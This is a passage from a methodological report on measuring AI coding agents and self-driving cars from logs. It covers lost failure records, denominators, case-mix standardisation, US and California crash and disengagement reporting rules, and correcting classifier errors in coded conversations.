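When a program crashes, it often loses the records of the events that led to the crash, because many programs hold records in memory for a few seconds and send them in batches. A lost network connection can have the same effect. Programs can recover many of these records by writing each one to disk before sending it and uploading any leftovers at the next start. The records are still lost if the machine never starts again or the user deletes the program.

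Users or administrators may turn telemetry off, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. If experienced developers opt out more often than beginners, the remaining data will overrepresent beginners' problems. A new consent screen can suddenly change coverage, so its date should be listed with the dates of model releases.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering the request. The provider may still have the counts and times it needs for billing, so it can track errors and delays but can't examine what went wrong in the text. Hospitals and banks have obvious reasons to want such terms, so some of the most sensitive uses are missing from any metric based on reading conversations. Suppose one customer accounts for 20 per cent of sessions, and 20 per cent of those sessions fail, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else's.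 The overall failure rate is 8 per cent. If that customer signs a zero-retention contract, the failure rate in the readable sessions drops to 5 per cent on the day the contract begins.

Deleting data makes metrics harder to compare over time. A company may delete message text after 30 days but keep daily totals for years. If it later improves the program that sorts conversations into categories, it can't run the new version on last year's text, so the long-term chart has a permanent break. Users also delete conversations, perhaps embarrassing or upsetting ones more than others, so March's failure rate may be lower when calculated in June than in April. Saving each month's result with the date it was calculated at least makes the difference visible.

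Privacy rules can also limit who may read the records that are kept. For example, an analyst may see only summaries of groups above a certain size. This protects individuals but hides failures that affect only a few people, and rare failures are often the serious ones. A small group of authorised reviewers can find some of these failures by reading a random sample of the records.

Some use never enters the company's logs. If a developer runs a freely downloadable model on a laptop, neither an AI provider nor the employer receives a record unless someone sets up an export. Employees also use personal accounts for work, which they may do because the company's tool failed at the task or blocked it. The failed attempt may then look like a short, quiet session in the company's logs, while the employee does the work elsewhere. Even within one organisation, records may be spread across many systems,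 and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the problems practitioners raised.

### How lost failures produce a false trend

The damage depends less on how many records are missing than on whether failures go missing more often than successes. Let *p* be the true share of sessions that fail, *f* the share of failures whose records disappear and *s* the share of successes whose records disappear. The failure rate in the logs is then:

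*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

If *f* and *s* are equal, the losses cancel out and the logged failure rate matches the true rate apart from random error, which is larger because there are fewer records. If *f* is larger than *s*, the logged rate is too low.

Suppose a system runs 1,000 sessions in a month and 100 fail. The software loses the records of 2 per cent of successes and 40 per cent of failures, perhaps because many failures are crashes. The logs then contain 882 successes and 60 failures, which gives a failure rate of 6.4 per cent instead of 10. The next month, the numbers of sessions and failures are the same, but an update makes crashes more abrupt and the software loses the records of 60 per cent of failures. The logs now contain 40 failures and give a rate of 4.3 per cent, so a manager would see failures down by a third.

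The same mechanism can hide a real decline in quality. Suppose that in the third month 150 sessions fail and the software loses the records of 62 per cent of them. The logs then contain 57 failures and 833 successes, so the logged failure rate returns to its first-month level of 6.4 per cent.

If the team knows from another source that there were 1,000 sessions, it can work out how wrong the logged rate could be. In the first month, 58 sessions are missing. If all of them succeeded, there were 60 failures and the true rate is 6.0 per cent. If all of them failed, there were 118 failures and the true rate is 11.8 per cent. The true rate lies between these bounds, provided the total is right and the software classified the recorded sessions correctly.

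| Month | True failure rate | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Coverage | Rate in the logs | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 882 | 60 | 94.2% | 6.4% | 6.0–11.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 882 | 40 | 92.2% | 4.3% | 4.0–11.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 833 | 57 | 89.0% | 6.4% | 5.7–16.7% |

In the first month, the logs cover 94 per cent of sessions but miss four in ten failures. The bounds for the first two months overlap almost completely, so the data give no good reason to believe that the system improved. A two-percentage-point fall in coverage is enough to produce the false trend when nearly all the newly missing sessions are failures.

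### Crash reports and better telemetry

US car-safety data show how unequal coverage can distort a comparison between companies. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An ADS does the driving itself, while a Level 2 system steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. The current version of the reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

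Some crash reports are due to NHTSA within five calendar days of the company receiving notice of the crash, so how much a company reports depends on how much it finds out. A carmaker whose cars automatically transmit data after an impact will learn of many crashes within minutes, while one without that connection may have to wait for an owner's complaint, a police inquiry or a lawsuit, and may never learn of the crash.

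When an AI company improves its monitoring, its published count of incidents may rise even if no more incidents occur. Carmakers face the same problem with crash reports. Suppose two carmakers have the same number of cars on the road, driving the same distance, and each has 200 reportable crashes in a year. The first hears of 90 per cent of its crashes and files 180 reports, while the second hears of 30 per cent and files 60. A newspaper that ranks carmakers by reports would call the first one's cars three times as dangerous. If the second then installed better telemetry, its reports could triple without any more crashes. The average crash it reports would probably also be less severe, because the crashes it already hears about are likely to be the worst ones, which lead to complaints and lawsuits.

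Changes to the order also complicate comparisons over time. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the third amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules. NHTSA's charts also now sort crashes by the type of system in use before the crash instead of by whether the vehicle had an ADS. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

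Duplicates can inflate the count, because NHTSA cautions that more than one company can report the same crash. Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objected that companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative of the crash and whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for. An analyst would especially want these three fields when trying to explain a change.

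The order seems likely to stay in this form for now. NHTSA announced a five-part package on self-driving vehicles on 30 July 2026, and none of the parts listed in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) changes the crash-reporting rules.

### Checking what is missing

The easiest check is to number the events in each session. If events 1 to 14 and 17 to 20 arrive, two are missing. This finds gaps in the middle of a session but not at the end, because a session that loses every event after 14 looks complete. Logging an event at the start and end of each session solves that problem. A session with a start but no end is then counted as "unknown", separate from successes and failures, instead of as a success because no error arrived. Neither method can find a session if none of its events arrive.

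Identifiers also help prevent double counting. A program that receives no confirmation for a record may send it again, so an unreliable network can raise the failure count even when the number of actual failures has not changed. In Toruk's design, each event has its own identifier, and the server ignores repeats.

Planted test events measure loss more directly. The team runs scripted sessions whose results it knows and checks how many arrive in the final dataset. It should plant failures of several kinds, including a program that stops without warning, because a test of only healthy sessions would miss the main problem, the loss of failure records. Suppose the team had planted 200 successes and 200 failures in the first month of the worked example, and 196 of the successes and 120 of the failures had reached the dataset. It would then estimate that the logs keep 98 per cent of successes and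 60 per cent of failures. Dividing the 882 recorded successes by 0.98 and the 60 recorded failures by 0.6 gives 900 and 100, which recovers the true failure rate of 10 per cent.

A real result would be less exact, because with 200 planted failures, random variation alone would leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point on either side of the corrected rate. A bigger concern is that the correction assumes planted failures go missing as often as real ones. A script running on a company server with a good connection will probably lose fewer records than a developer on hotel wi-fi, so the test sessions should run on ordinary users' machines where possible. The planted sessions also need a label so that the analyst can remove them from the published metric.

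A company can check its logs for missing records by comparing them with the provider's invoice, which comes from a separate system. It can compare the number of requests or tokens for each day and each account. If the invoice covers 10 million tokens and the logs contain 9 million, a tenth of the billed use is missing from the logs. Requests are the better unit if the invoice includes them, since a few very long sessions can account for most of the tokens. A higher total in the logs than on the invoice suggests duplicates or a difference in how the two systems count. For instance, OpenTelemetry specifies that input tokens should include those read from a cache, while an invoice may list them separately.

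Comparing the logs with billing records also misses some activity. A provider may not charge for requests that fail on its servers, so the invoice can omit the same failures as the logs. Use of local models and personal accounts doesn't appear on the company's invoice either. To find that use, a company can look at expense claims for AI subscriptions, survey its staff or compare the code that developers say an agent wrote with the sessions in the log.

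When a check finds missing sessions, following up a small random sample can be more informative than speculating about all of them. Of the 58 sessions missing in the first month, a team might pick 20 at random, contact their users and learn that 14 had failed. If the same 70 per cent rate applies to all 58, about 41 of them failed, and the estimate for the month is 101 failures in 1,000 sessions, or 10.1 per cent. The sample is small, but it considerably narrows the possible range of 6.0 to 11.8 per cent.

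The team should show coverage beside every metric, on the same chart and for the same slice. "Failures: 4.3 per cent, from 92.2 per cent of sessions, possible range 4.0 to 11.8" is harder to misread than 4.3 per cent alone. An overall coverage figure isn't enough because coverage can differ between slices. If it is 99 per cent on company servers and 60 per cent on laptops, a shift of work from one to the other would move the metric. If the team doesn't know the total number of sessions, it should report coverage as unknown, not 100 per cent.

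### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some logging compulsory for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Four provisions matter most here:

- Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
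- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its own control.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance actively and systematically throughout its lifetime.

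These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as toys and lifts. An ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

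Article 12 leaves most of the design to the provider. It specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. None of the four provisions sets a minimum coverage, so a provider could build the required logging, keep every log for six months and still have no record of 40 per cent of its system's failures.

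An international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually supply more detail. A draft went out for comment in 2025. A team that plans to rely on it should check whether ISO has published the final edition, since the requirements may have changed.

A company that keeps only six months of logs can't compare this December with last December, and data-protection law may prevent it from keeping personal data for longer. Daily totals for each model version and type of session usually contain no personal data if the groups are large enough, so the company can keep those totals, along with their coverage, after deleting the conversations.

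## Defining the count, the denominator and the unit

Long-running totals are useful only if everyone who adds to them counts the same thing. Even with complete logs, two analysts can report different interruption rates for the same week. One might count every press of the stop key and divide by sessions, while the other ignores presses that came after the agent had finished and divides by turns. Both methods are valid, but a manager who compares one analyst's figure for May with the other's for June may mistake the difference in method for a change in how often users interrupt the agent.

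### A definition sheet for user interruptions

A definition sheet puts each of these choices in writing. This is how one might look for a coding agent:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event counted | A user stops the agent while it is working, with the stop key or button |
| Exclusions | Stops after the final answer, rejected permission prompts, messages sent without stopping the agent, automatic time-outs, planted test sessions |
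| Denominator | All turns in which the agent began work, including those that ended in an error |
| Unit | Interrupted turns per 100 turns (two stops in one turn count once) |
| Time window | Monday to Sunday in UTC, by the turn's start time, calculated ten days after the week ends |
| Data source | Event log of the desktop program, with coverage shown beside each value |
| Version | 3, in use since 1 June (version 2 included rejected permission prompts) |
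| Owner | A named analyst who approves changes and answers questions |

The ten-day wait gives late records time to arrive. The owner matters because someone has to rule on cases that the sheet didn't foresee.

The exclusions need the most thought. Suppose a developer sees the agent searching the wrong folder and types "look in payments" without pressing stop. The agent changes course, so the developer has intervened even though the agent never stopped. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,265 sessions from 43 developers' daily work with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its rules attribute the agent's next step after such a message to the tool and not to the user, because the software delivers the message together with the next tool result. The sheet above excludes these messages. A team could reasonably include them, but it has to decide which to do. If an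 update makes such messages easier to send, developers will probably press stop less often, and the interruption rate will fall even if the agent is no better.

When someone improves the definition, the team should calculate both versions for a few weeks. If version 2 gives 8 interruptions per 100 turns and version 3 gives 6 for the same weeks, readers can see how much of the drop on the changeover date came from the new definition. If the old logs still exist, the team can also recalculate earlier months with the new definition.

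### One month with four trends

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. In this invented example, each turn has at most one interruption:

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 500 | 720 | +44% |
| Tool calls | 50,000 | 90,000 | +80% |
| Turns | 5,000 | 6,000 | +20% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,440 | +44% |
| Users | 100 | 160 | +60% |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 10 | 8 | −20% |
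| Interruptions per 100 turns | 10 | 12 | +20% |
| Interruptions per session | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Interruptions per user | 5 | 4.5 | −10% |

All four rates are correct. In June the agent made 15 tool calls per turn instead of 10. Each call was less likely to be interrupted, but each turn contained more calls, so a larger share of turns ended in an interruption. Users also sent fewer messages per session, which cancelled out the rise per turn. The rate per user fell because people opened nine sessions each instead of ten.

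The right denominator depends on the question. Interruptions per tool call measure how often a single action makes someone step in. Interruptions per turn show how likely users are to let a request finish, and interruptions per user show how often each person has to step in. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, interruptions rose per turn among experienced outside users but fell per session among Anthropic's own staff, so the different denominators may explain some of the contrast.

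Tool calls are an unreliable denominator because engineers can change what one call contains. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining several calls into one to reduce delays. If the product in the example had done this in June, making 60,000 calls instead of 90,000 for the same work, the rate would have risen to 12 per 1,000.

Sessions are also an unreliable denominator for comparing products. In the *TraceLab* data, the average Codex session contained about 183 tool calls and the average Claude Code session about 53. If users interrupted both agents at the same rate per call, Codex would have 3.4 times as many interruptions per session.

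### Heavy users

Usage is also uneven across sessions, which an average doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues found a mean of 101 tool calls per session but a median of 25, and the longest 1 per cent of sessions had at least 1,438 calls each. About 43 of the 4,265 sessions therefore account for at least 14 per cent of all tool calls, so they heavily influence any rate calculated per tool call.

The same thing happens with users. Suppose 95 of a company's 100 users run 40 turns each in a month and the other five run 1,240 each. The five heavy users account for 6,200 of the 10,000 turns. They interrupt 2 per cent of their turns and everyone else interrupts 10 per cent, so the total is 124 + 380 = 504 interruptions, or about 5 per cent of turns. If the heavy users start a new project and their rate rises to 6 per cent, the company's rate rises to about 7.5 per cent, although the other 95 users' rate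 hasn't changed.

Averaging each user's own rate gives every person equal weight and yields 9.6 per cent before the new project and 9.8 per cent after it. This average describes the typical user better, but it counts someone with two turns as much as someone with a thousand. Publishing both figures is worthwhile, as is checking whether the trend still appears when the five heaviest users are left out. Estimates of random error should also treat the user as the unit, because ten thousand turns mostly from five people contain much less information than ten thousand turns from ten thousand people.

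### Case mix and standardisation

An agent's overall failure rate can rise because its tasks get harder, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Suppose an agent fails on 5 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each type's share of the work. With 80 per cent easy tasks, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent. If users start to trust the agent with harder work and the mix becomes 50/50, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 per cent, although the agent still fails at the same rate on each type of task.

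Direct standardisation removes this effect. The analyst takes the failure rates from the new period and applies the shares from the old one, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent again. The same calculation can reveal a decline that the raw rate hides:

| Period | Failure on easy tasks | Failure on hard tasks | Easy/hard mix | Raw rate | Rate standardised to 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
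| Start | 5% | 20% | 80/20 | 8% | 8% |
| Same agent, harder work | 5% | 20% | 50/50 | 12.5% | 8% |
| Worse agent, easier work | 6% | 24% | 90/10 | 7.8% | 9.6% |

In the last row, the agent is a fifth worse at both kinds of task than at the start, yet the raw rate is slightly lower.

Real shifts in case mix can be large, as the decline of debugging in Claude Code showed. To standardise for such a shift, a team needs a label for each task. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which builds a test of coding agents from real use, offers one possible set of labels. It sampled 20,000 traces from June and July 2026, found 14,603 that concerned code and labelled them by task type, usage scenario, technical domain and user role. It drew roughly equal numbers of traces each day, so the sample overrepresents weekend work if traffic is lighter at weekends. An analyst who wanted the true mix would have to weight each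 day by its traffic. Labelling text also introduces errors.

Difficulty labels must not depend on how well the agent did. Labelling a task hard if it took more than 50 tool calls is easy, because the log already contains the count, but an agent that gets worse may need 60 calls for work that used to take 30. Its easy tasks then move into the hard group, and standardisation removes part of the decline the team was trying to detect. Labels based on the user's request or the size of the project avoid most of this problem.

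The choice of mix can also determine whether the standardised failure rate rises or falls. Suppose failures on easy tasks fall from 5 to 4 per cent while failures on hard tasks rise from 20 to 23 per cent. The total falls from 8 to 7.8 per cent with an 80/20 mix of easy and hard tasks, but rises from 12.5 to 13.5 per cent with a 50/50 mix. No neutral mix settles whether the agent improved, so the team should publish the rate for each type of task beside the standardised total. Standardisation can't help with a type of task that didn't exist in the old period, and it can't correct for tasks in the hard group getting harder.

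### Events that nobody recorded

Logs record interruptions directly, but an analyst may have to infer other events, such as context compaction, from their effects. A coding agent sends its working history, called the context, to the model at every step. When the context nears the model's maximum input length, the software compacts it by replacing it with a short summary. Compaction is worth counting because the agent may lose details it needs later.

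Some logs do mark compactions. Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, list compaction boundaries among the contents of a coding agent's session log. The *TraceLab* team at the University of Washington instead inferred them from the number of tokens in the model's input at each step. The method appears on the project's website, in SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* A drop in context size counts as a compaction only if it meets all three of these conditions:

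| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The context shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens in one step | Small trims, such as those Codex sometimes makes when a user starts a new request |
| Before the drop, the context was at least 75% of the largest size seen in that session | Large drops that happen far below the session's peak |
| The context doesn't return to 75% of its earlier size within the next three steps, and at least one step follows | Brief dips caused by branching or editing a conversation, and drops at the very end of a session |

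For example, a drop in context from 160,000 tokens to 30,000 counts as a compaction if the context then grows to 45,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and never exceeds about 213,000 during the session. The drop doesn't count if the context jumps back to 150,000 on the next step.

Each condition will also miss some real compactions. A summary that shortens the history from 100,000 tokens to 40,000 removes only 60,000, which is just below the first threshold. An agent that reads several long files straight after a compaction may fill its context again within three steps. The second condition can also exclude a compaction that was previously counted, because a session's peak can rise later. If the session in the example continues the next day and reaches 400,000 tokens, perhaps with a different model, then 160,000 is only 40 per cent of the peak and the first day's compaction is no longer counted. The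 definition sheet should therefore limit the count to closed sessions. It should also list all the thresholds, because anyone running the project's code can change them.

In the website's larger dataset of 8,058 sessions, 2,520 of the 2,750 drops of at least 64,000 tokens (92 per cent) met the other two conditions. That is the share of large drops that pass the test, so it doesn't support SyFI TraceLab's conclusion that the test rarely produces a false positive. Calculating a false-positive rate would require knowing how many of those 2,520 drops were really compactions. The team could find out by comparing a sample with sessions whose logs mark compactions.

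The denominator also matters for inferred events. In the paper's dataset, Codex averaged 0.78 compactions per session and Claude Code averaged 0.11, a sevenfold difference. But Codex sessions were much longer. Per 1,000 steps, where a step is one call to the model together with any tool calls it makes, Codex had about 5.7 compactions and Claude Code had about 2.0, less than a threefold difference.

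### California's disengagement reports

A metric's definition matters even more when outsiders use it to judge companies. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each disengagement to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reproduces the old definition of a disengagement, which was a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, the definition also covered deactivations needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

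The companies filed these reports once a year. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), they gave the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and each car's autonomous miles by month. It was easy to divide miles by disengagements, and the result looked like a safety ranking. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo and Cruise had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles (roughly 10,000 miles per disengagement), Pony AI had 0.2 (roughly 5,000) and Zoox had 0.6 (roughly 1,700).

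The DMV never endorsed such rankings, and its press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The main obstacle to comparison is case mix, since companies may drive on different types of road. Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in city centres. If one company does 90 per cent of its driving on motorways and the other does 90 per cent in city centres, the first gets about 5,300 miles per disengagement and the second about 1,100, which looks almost five times worse. An analyst could standardise the rates if the reports broke down the miles by type of road, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they did not.

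The numerator varied too, because whether safe operation "required" a takeover was a matter of judgement. A cautious company could report many events that a stricter reader of the rule would leave out. Even the DMV, in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the definition in the regulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) also uses a broader definition, under which a disengagement is any event that ends automated driving, and notes in a footnote that California's definition is narrower. The DMV also set no fixed categories for causes, so researchers made up their own, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes.

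Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use these disengagement reports to argue that accurate data collected for regulatory oversight can still be unfit for comparing systems, because the events, the opportunities for them and the conditions of use differ between companies. They propose that anyone making a comparison first write down how each of these matches the claim. They have not tested whether this leads to better comparisons, but the disengagement reports support their diagnosis. Researchers still make the mistake of comparing companies on these data. For example, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) tabulates disengagement rates by company and converts Waymo's rate of one per 60,000 miles into one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that between one in 12 and one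 in 50 disengagements would have ended in an accident.

### What the measure rewarded

A company could improve its figure without making the car any better. It could add miles on quiet roads, or test its riskiest new software on private land, in another state or in simulation, none of which the reports covered. It could also make the car slower to hand back control, or tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Telling drivers to wait is the most worrying option because it makes the test more dangerous.

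Good safety testing could also make a company's disengagement figure worse. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* notes that some disengagements came from planned fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure to see how the car and driver respond. A company that ran these tests often would look worse than one that never ran them.

The rule creates these incentives, but that doesn't prove that any company acted on them. Still, outsiders had little way to tell from the reports whether the technology had improved or a company had changed how it tested it.

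The reports also left out commercial service, because companies didn't have to report disengagements during operations under a deployment permit. Companies with testing permits drove a combined total of a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, over half of them with passengers. As the technology matured, the reports therefore covered a smaller share of its driving.

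### The rules since April 2026

California has now dropped disengagement reports. The DMV formally proposed new regulations in April 2025, revised them in December 2025 and January 2026, and announced their approval on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It explained that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights and that the new measures focus on system failures instead of operational decisions or cautious driving. The testing rules in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require these reports:

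| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, and someone has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | The system cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more |
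| Miles travelled | Autonomous miles on public roads for each car, split by type of testing permit |
| Collisions | The same information that the federal crash-reporting order requires |

Collision reporting has no delayed start, but the other four reports become compulsory 120 days after the regulations take effect. The DMV announced that some provisions took effect immediately. If the 120 days run from the day of approval, the new reports became compulsory on 26 August 2026. The reports on system failures, immobilisations and miles also cover commercial deployment, which closes the largest gap in the old data.

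Some of the new definitions leave companies much less room for interpretation. Sensors can measure hard braking, and the thresholds are exact. Companies must report a system failure even if their simulations predict that the car would have been fine without a takeover. They must also choose causes from a fixed list. But someone still has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or just out of caution, and the company has a reason to prefer the second answer.

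The new figures can't continue the old series. A system failure is a narrower event than a disengagement, so counts would probably fall even if the cars drove as before. The published disengagement data end on 30 November 2025, about nine months before the new reports appear to have begun, so the two series have no overlap from which to estimate the effect of the new definition.

Comparisons between companies will remain difficult because the mileage reports don't break down miles by type of road or speed limit. This matters especially for hard braking, which is counted only on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Suppose two companies each have one such event per 1,000 miles on those roads. If the first does 80 per cent of its driving there and the second does 20 per cent, they will show 0.8 and 0.2 events per 1,000 total miles. The second will look four times better because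 most of its miles are on streets where hard braking isn't counted.

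## Sorting conversations and transcripts into categories

Sensors can measure hard braking, and a coding agent's log can record each press of the stop key. But evidence that the agent ignored an instruction or that a user is thinking about suicide is in the text of the conversation, so a team has to code the text before it can count such cases. Coding means assigning text or events to categories, and a rule, a human reader or a model can do it. Any rate computed from coded text includes the coder's mistakes. When a category is rare, even a tiny rate of false positives can account for most of the count.

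### Keyword rules, human readers and language models

Suppose a team wants to count how often users complain that its coding agent ignored an instruction. The simplest method is a keyword rule that flags every message containing "I told you". The rule flags "I told you not to touch the tests", but it also flags "I told you about the login page, so let's start there", which isn't a complaint. It misses complaints worded differently, such as "Why are the tests gone again?"

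A human reader would probably get all three right, but reading a million conversations at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours. A language model with written instructions can read all of them and handles most paraphrases, though its mistakes are harder to predict.

| | Keyword rule | Human readers | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | Highest, so they can usually read only a sample | In between, and a cheap first filter can reduce it |
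| Consistency | The same text always gets the same label | Readers differ from each other, and one reader's standards shift over weeks | Fairly repeatable until someone changes the model or the prompt |
| Typical errors | Misses paraphrase, sarcasm and other languages; flags quotations and other meanings | Overlooks details in long transcripts; applies a personal threshold | Misreads many similar conversations in the same way |

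For trends, the most important difference between human readers and a model is that the model repeats the same errors. Ten readers with different habits will partly cancel out each other's errors, but a model that mistakes sarcasm for praise will do so in every sarcastic conversation, and coding ten times as many conversations won't correct this.

A language model costs more to run than a simple rule but isn't always more accurate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited systems that recommend items and sometimes name one that isn't in the catalogue. It compared a language model with five other methods of checking the titles. The model's estimate of how often this happened was off by 7.5 percentage points in its worst catalogue, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 28 to 53 points. But on the Yelp catalogue, a simple rule that compares sets of words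 was off by 5 points, against the model's 7.5. Rules suit title matching, but not judgments such as whether someone has become dependent on a chatbot.

### Writing a codebook and measuring agreement

A codebook is the written set of rules for assigning each category. Kirgis and colleagues describe writing one as a funnel: start with a very general question, read transcripts to find the cases that cause confusion, and narrow the question into necessary and sufficient conditions. An entry for the complaint above could look like this:

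| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Complaint about an ignored instruction |
| Definition | The user objects that the agent broke or skipped an instruction given earlier in the session |
| Counts | "I told you not to touch the tests" |
| Doesn't count | The user changes their mind, or pastes in someone else's complaint |
| Ruling on a hard case | Sarcasm counts if the earlier instruction appears in the session |
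| What the coder sees | The whole session up to the complaint |
| Unit | One yes or no per session |

Coders can use examples to settle many disagreements that a category's definition leaves open. Rao and colleagues, who coded workshop statements for NIST, published a codebook with representative quotations for each category.

The team then has to find out whether the rules work:

1. Two people code the same sample without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's.
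2. The team measures their agreement separately for each category.
3. The two coders discuss every disagreement, and the team rewrites the unclear rule.
4. They code a fresh sample, and repeat until agreement stops improving.
5. The team freezes the codebook under a version number, together with the classifier's model version, prompt and settings.
6. It tests the classifier against human labels on conversations that nobody used while writing the codebook or the prompt.
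7. It repeats the test whenever the classifier or the monitored model changes.

It's easy to break the first rule by accident. In the audit of recommenders, people entered their labels on a form that showed the model's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards the verdict, so the model's measured accuracy is probably too high.

Raw agreement is a poor measure for rare categories, because two readers who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes", then:

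κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers code 1,000 sessions. Both find a complaint in 10, each finds one in 10 more that the other doesn't flag, and neither finds one in the remaining 970. They agree on 98 per cent of sessions. But each flagged 2 per cent of sessions, so chance would give 0.02² + 0.98² = 96.1 per cent agreement, and kappa is only 0.49. The readers agreed on 10 of the 30 sessions that at least one of them flagged. If each reader had flagged half the sessions, the same 98 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.96.

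A low kappa can mean that the codebook is vague or that the category is a matter of opinion. A high kappa shows only that the two readers apply the rules the same way, and both readers could be making the same mistake.

### How a small error distorts a rare category

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a million conversations are true cases, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent:

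| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.19 per cent of conversations, almost twice the true rate of 0.1 per cent, and fewer than half of its flags are correct. Because there are 999 non-cases for every case, wrongly flagging one non-case in a thousand produces more false flags than true ones.

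A team that knows both error rates can work backwards to the true rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate is the sum of the true cases caught and the non-cases flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

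true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which recovers the true rate of 0.1 per cent.

The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose specificity falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent without anyone noticing. The classifier now flags 0.29 per cent of conversations. The team still puts 99.9 per cent into the formula and gets 0.21 per cent, so its chart shows the problem doubling even though the true rate hasn't changed.

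People would have to label about 15,000 non-cases to estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points on either side, with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the corrected rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16 per cent. With only 500 labelled non-cases, the corrected rate is 0.21 per cent if the classifier flags none of them and below zero if it flags one. In the audit of recommenders, one catalogue had only three labelled items for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

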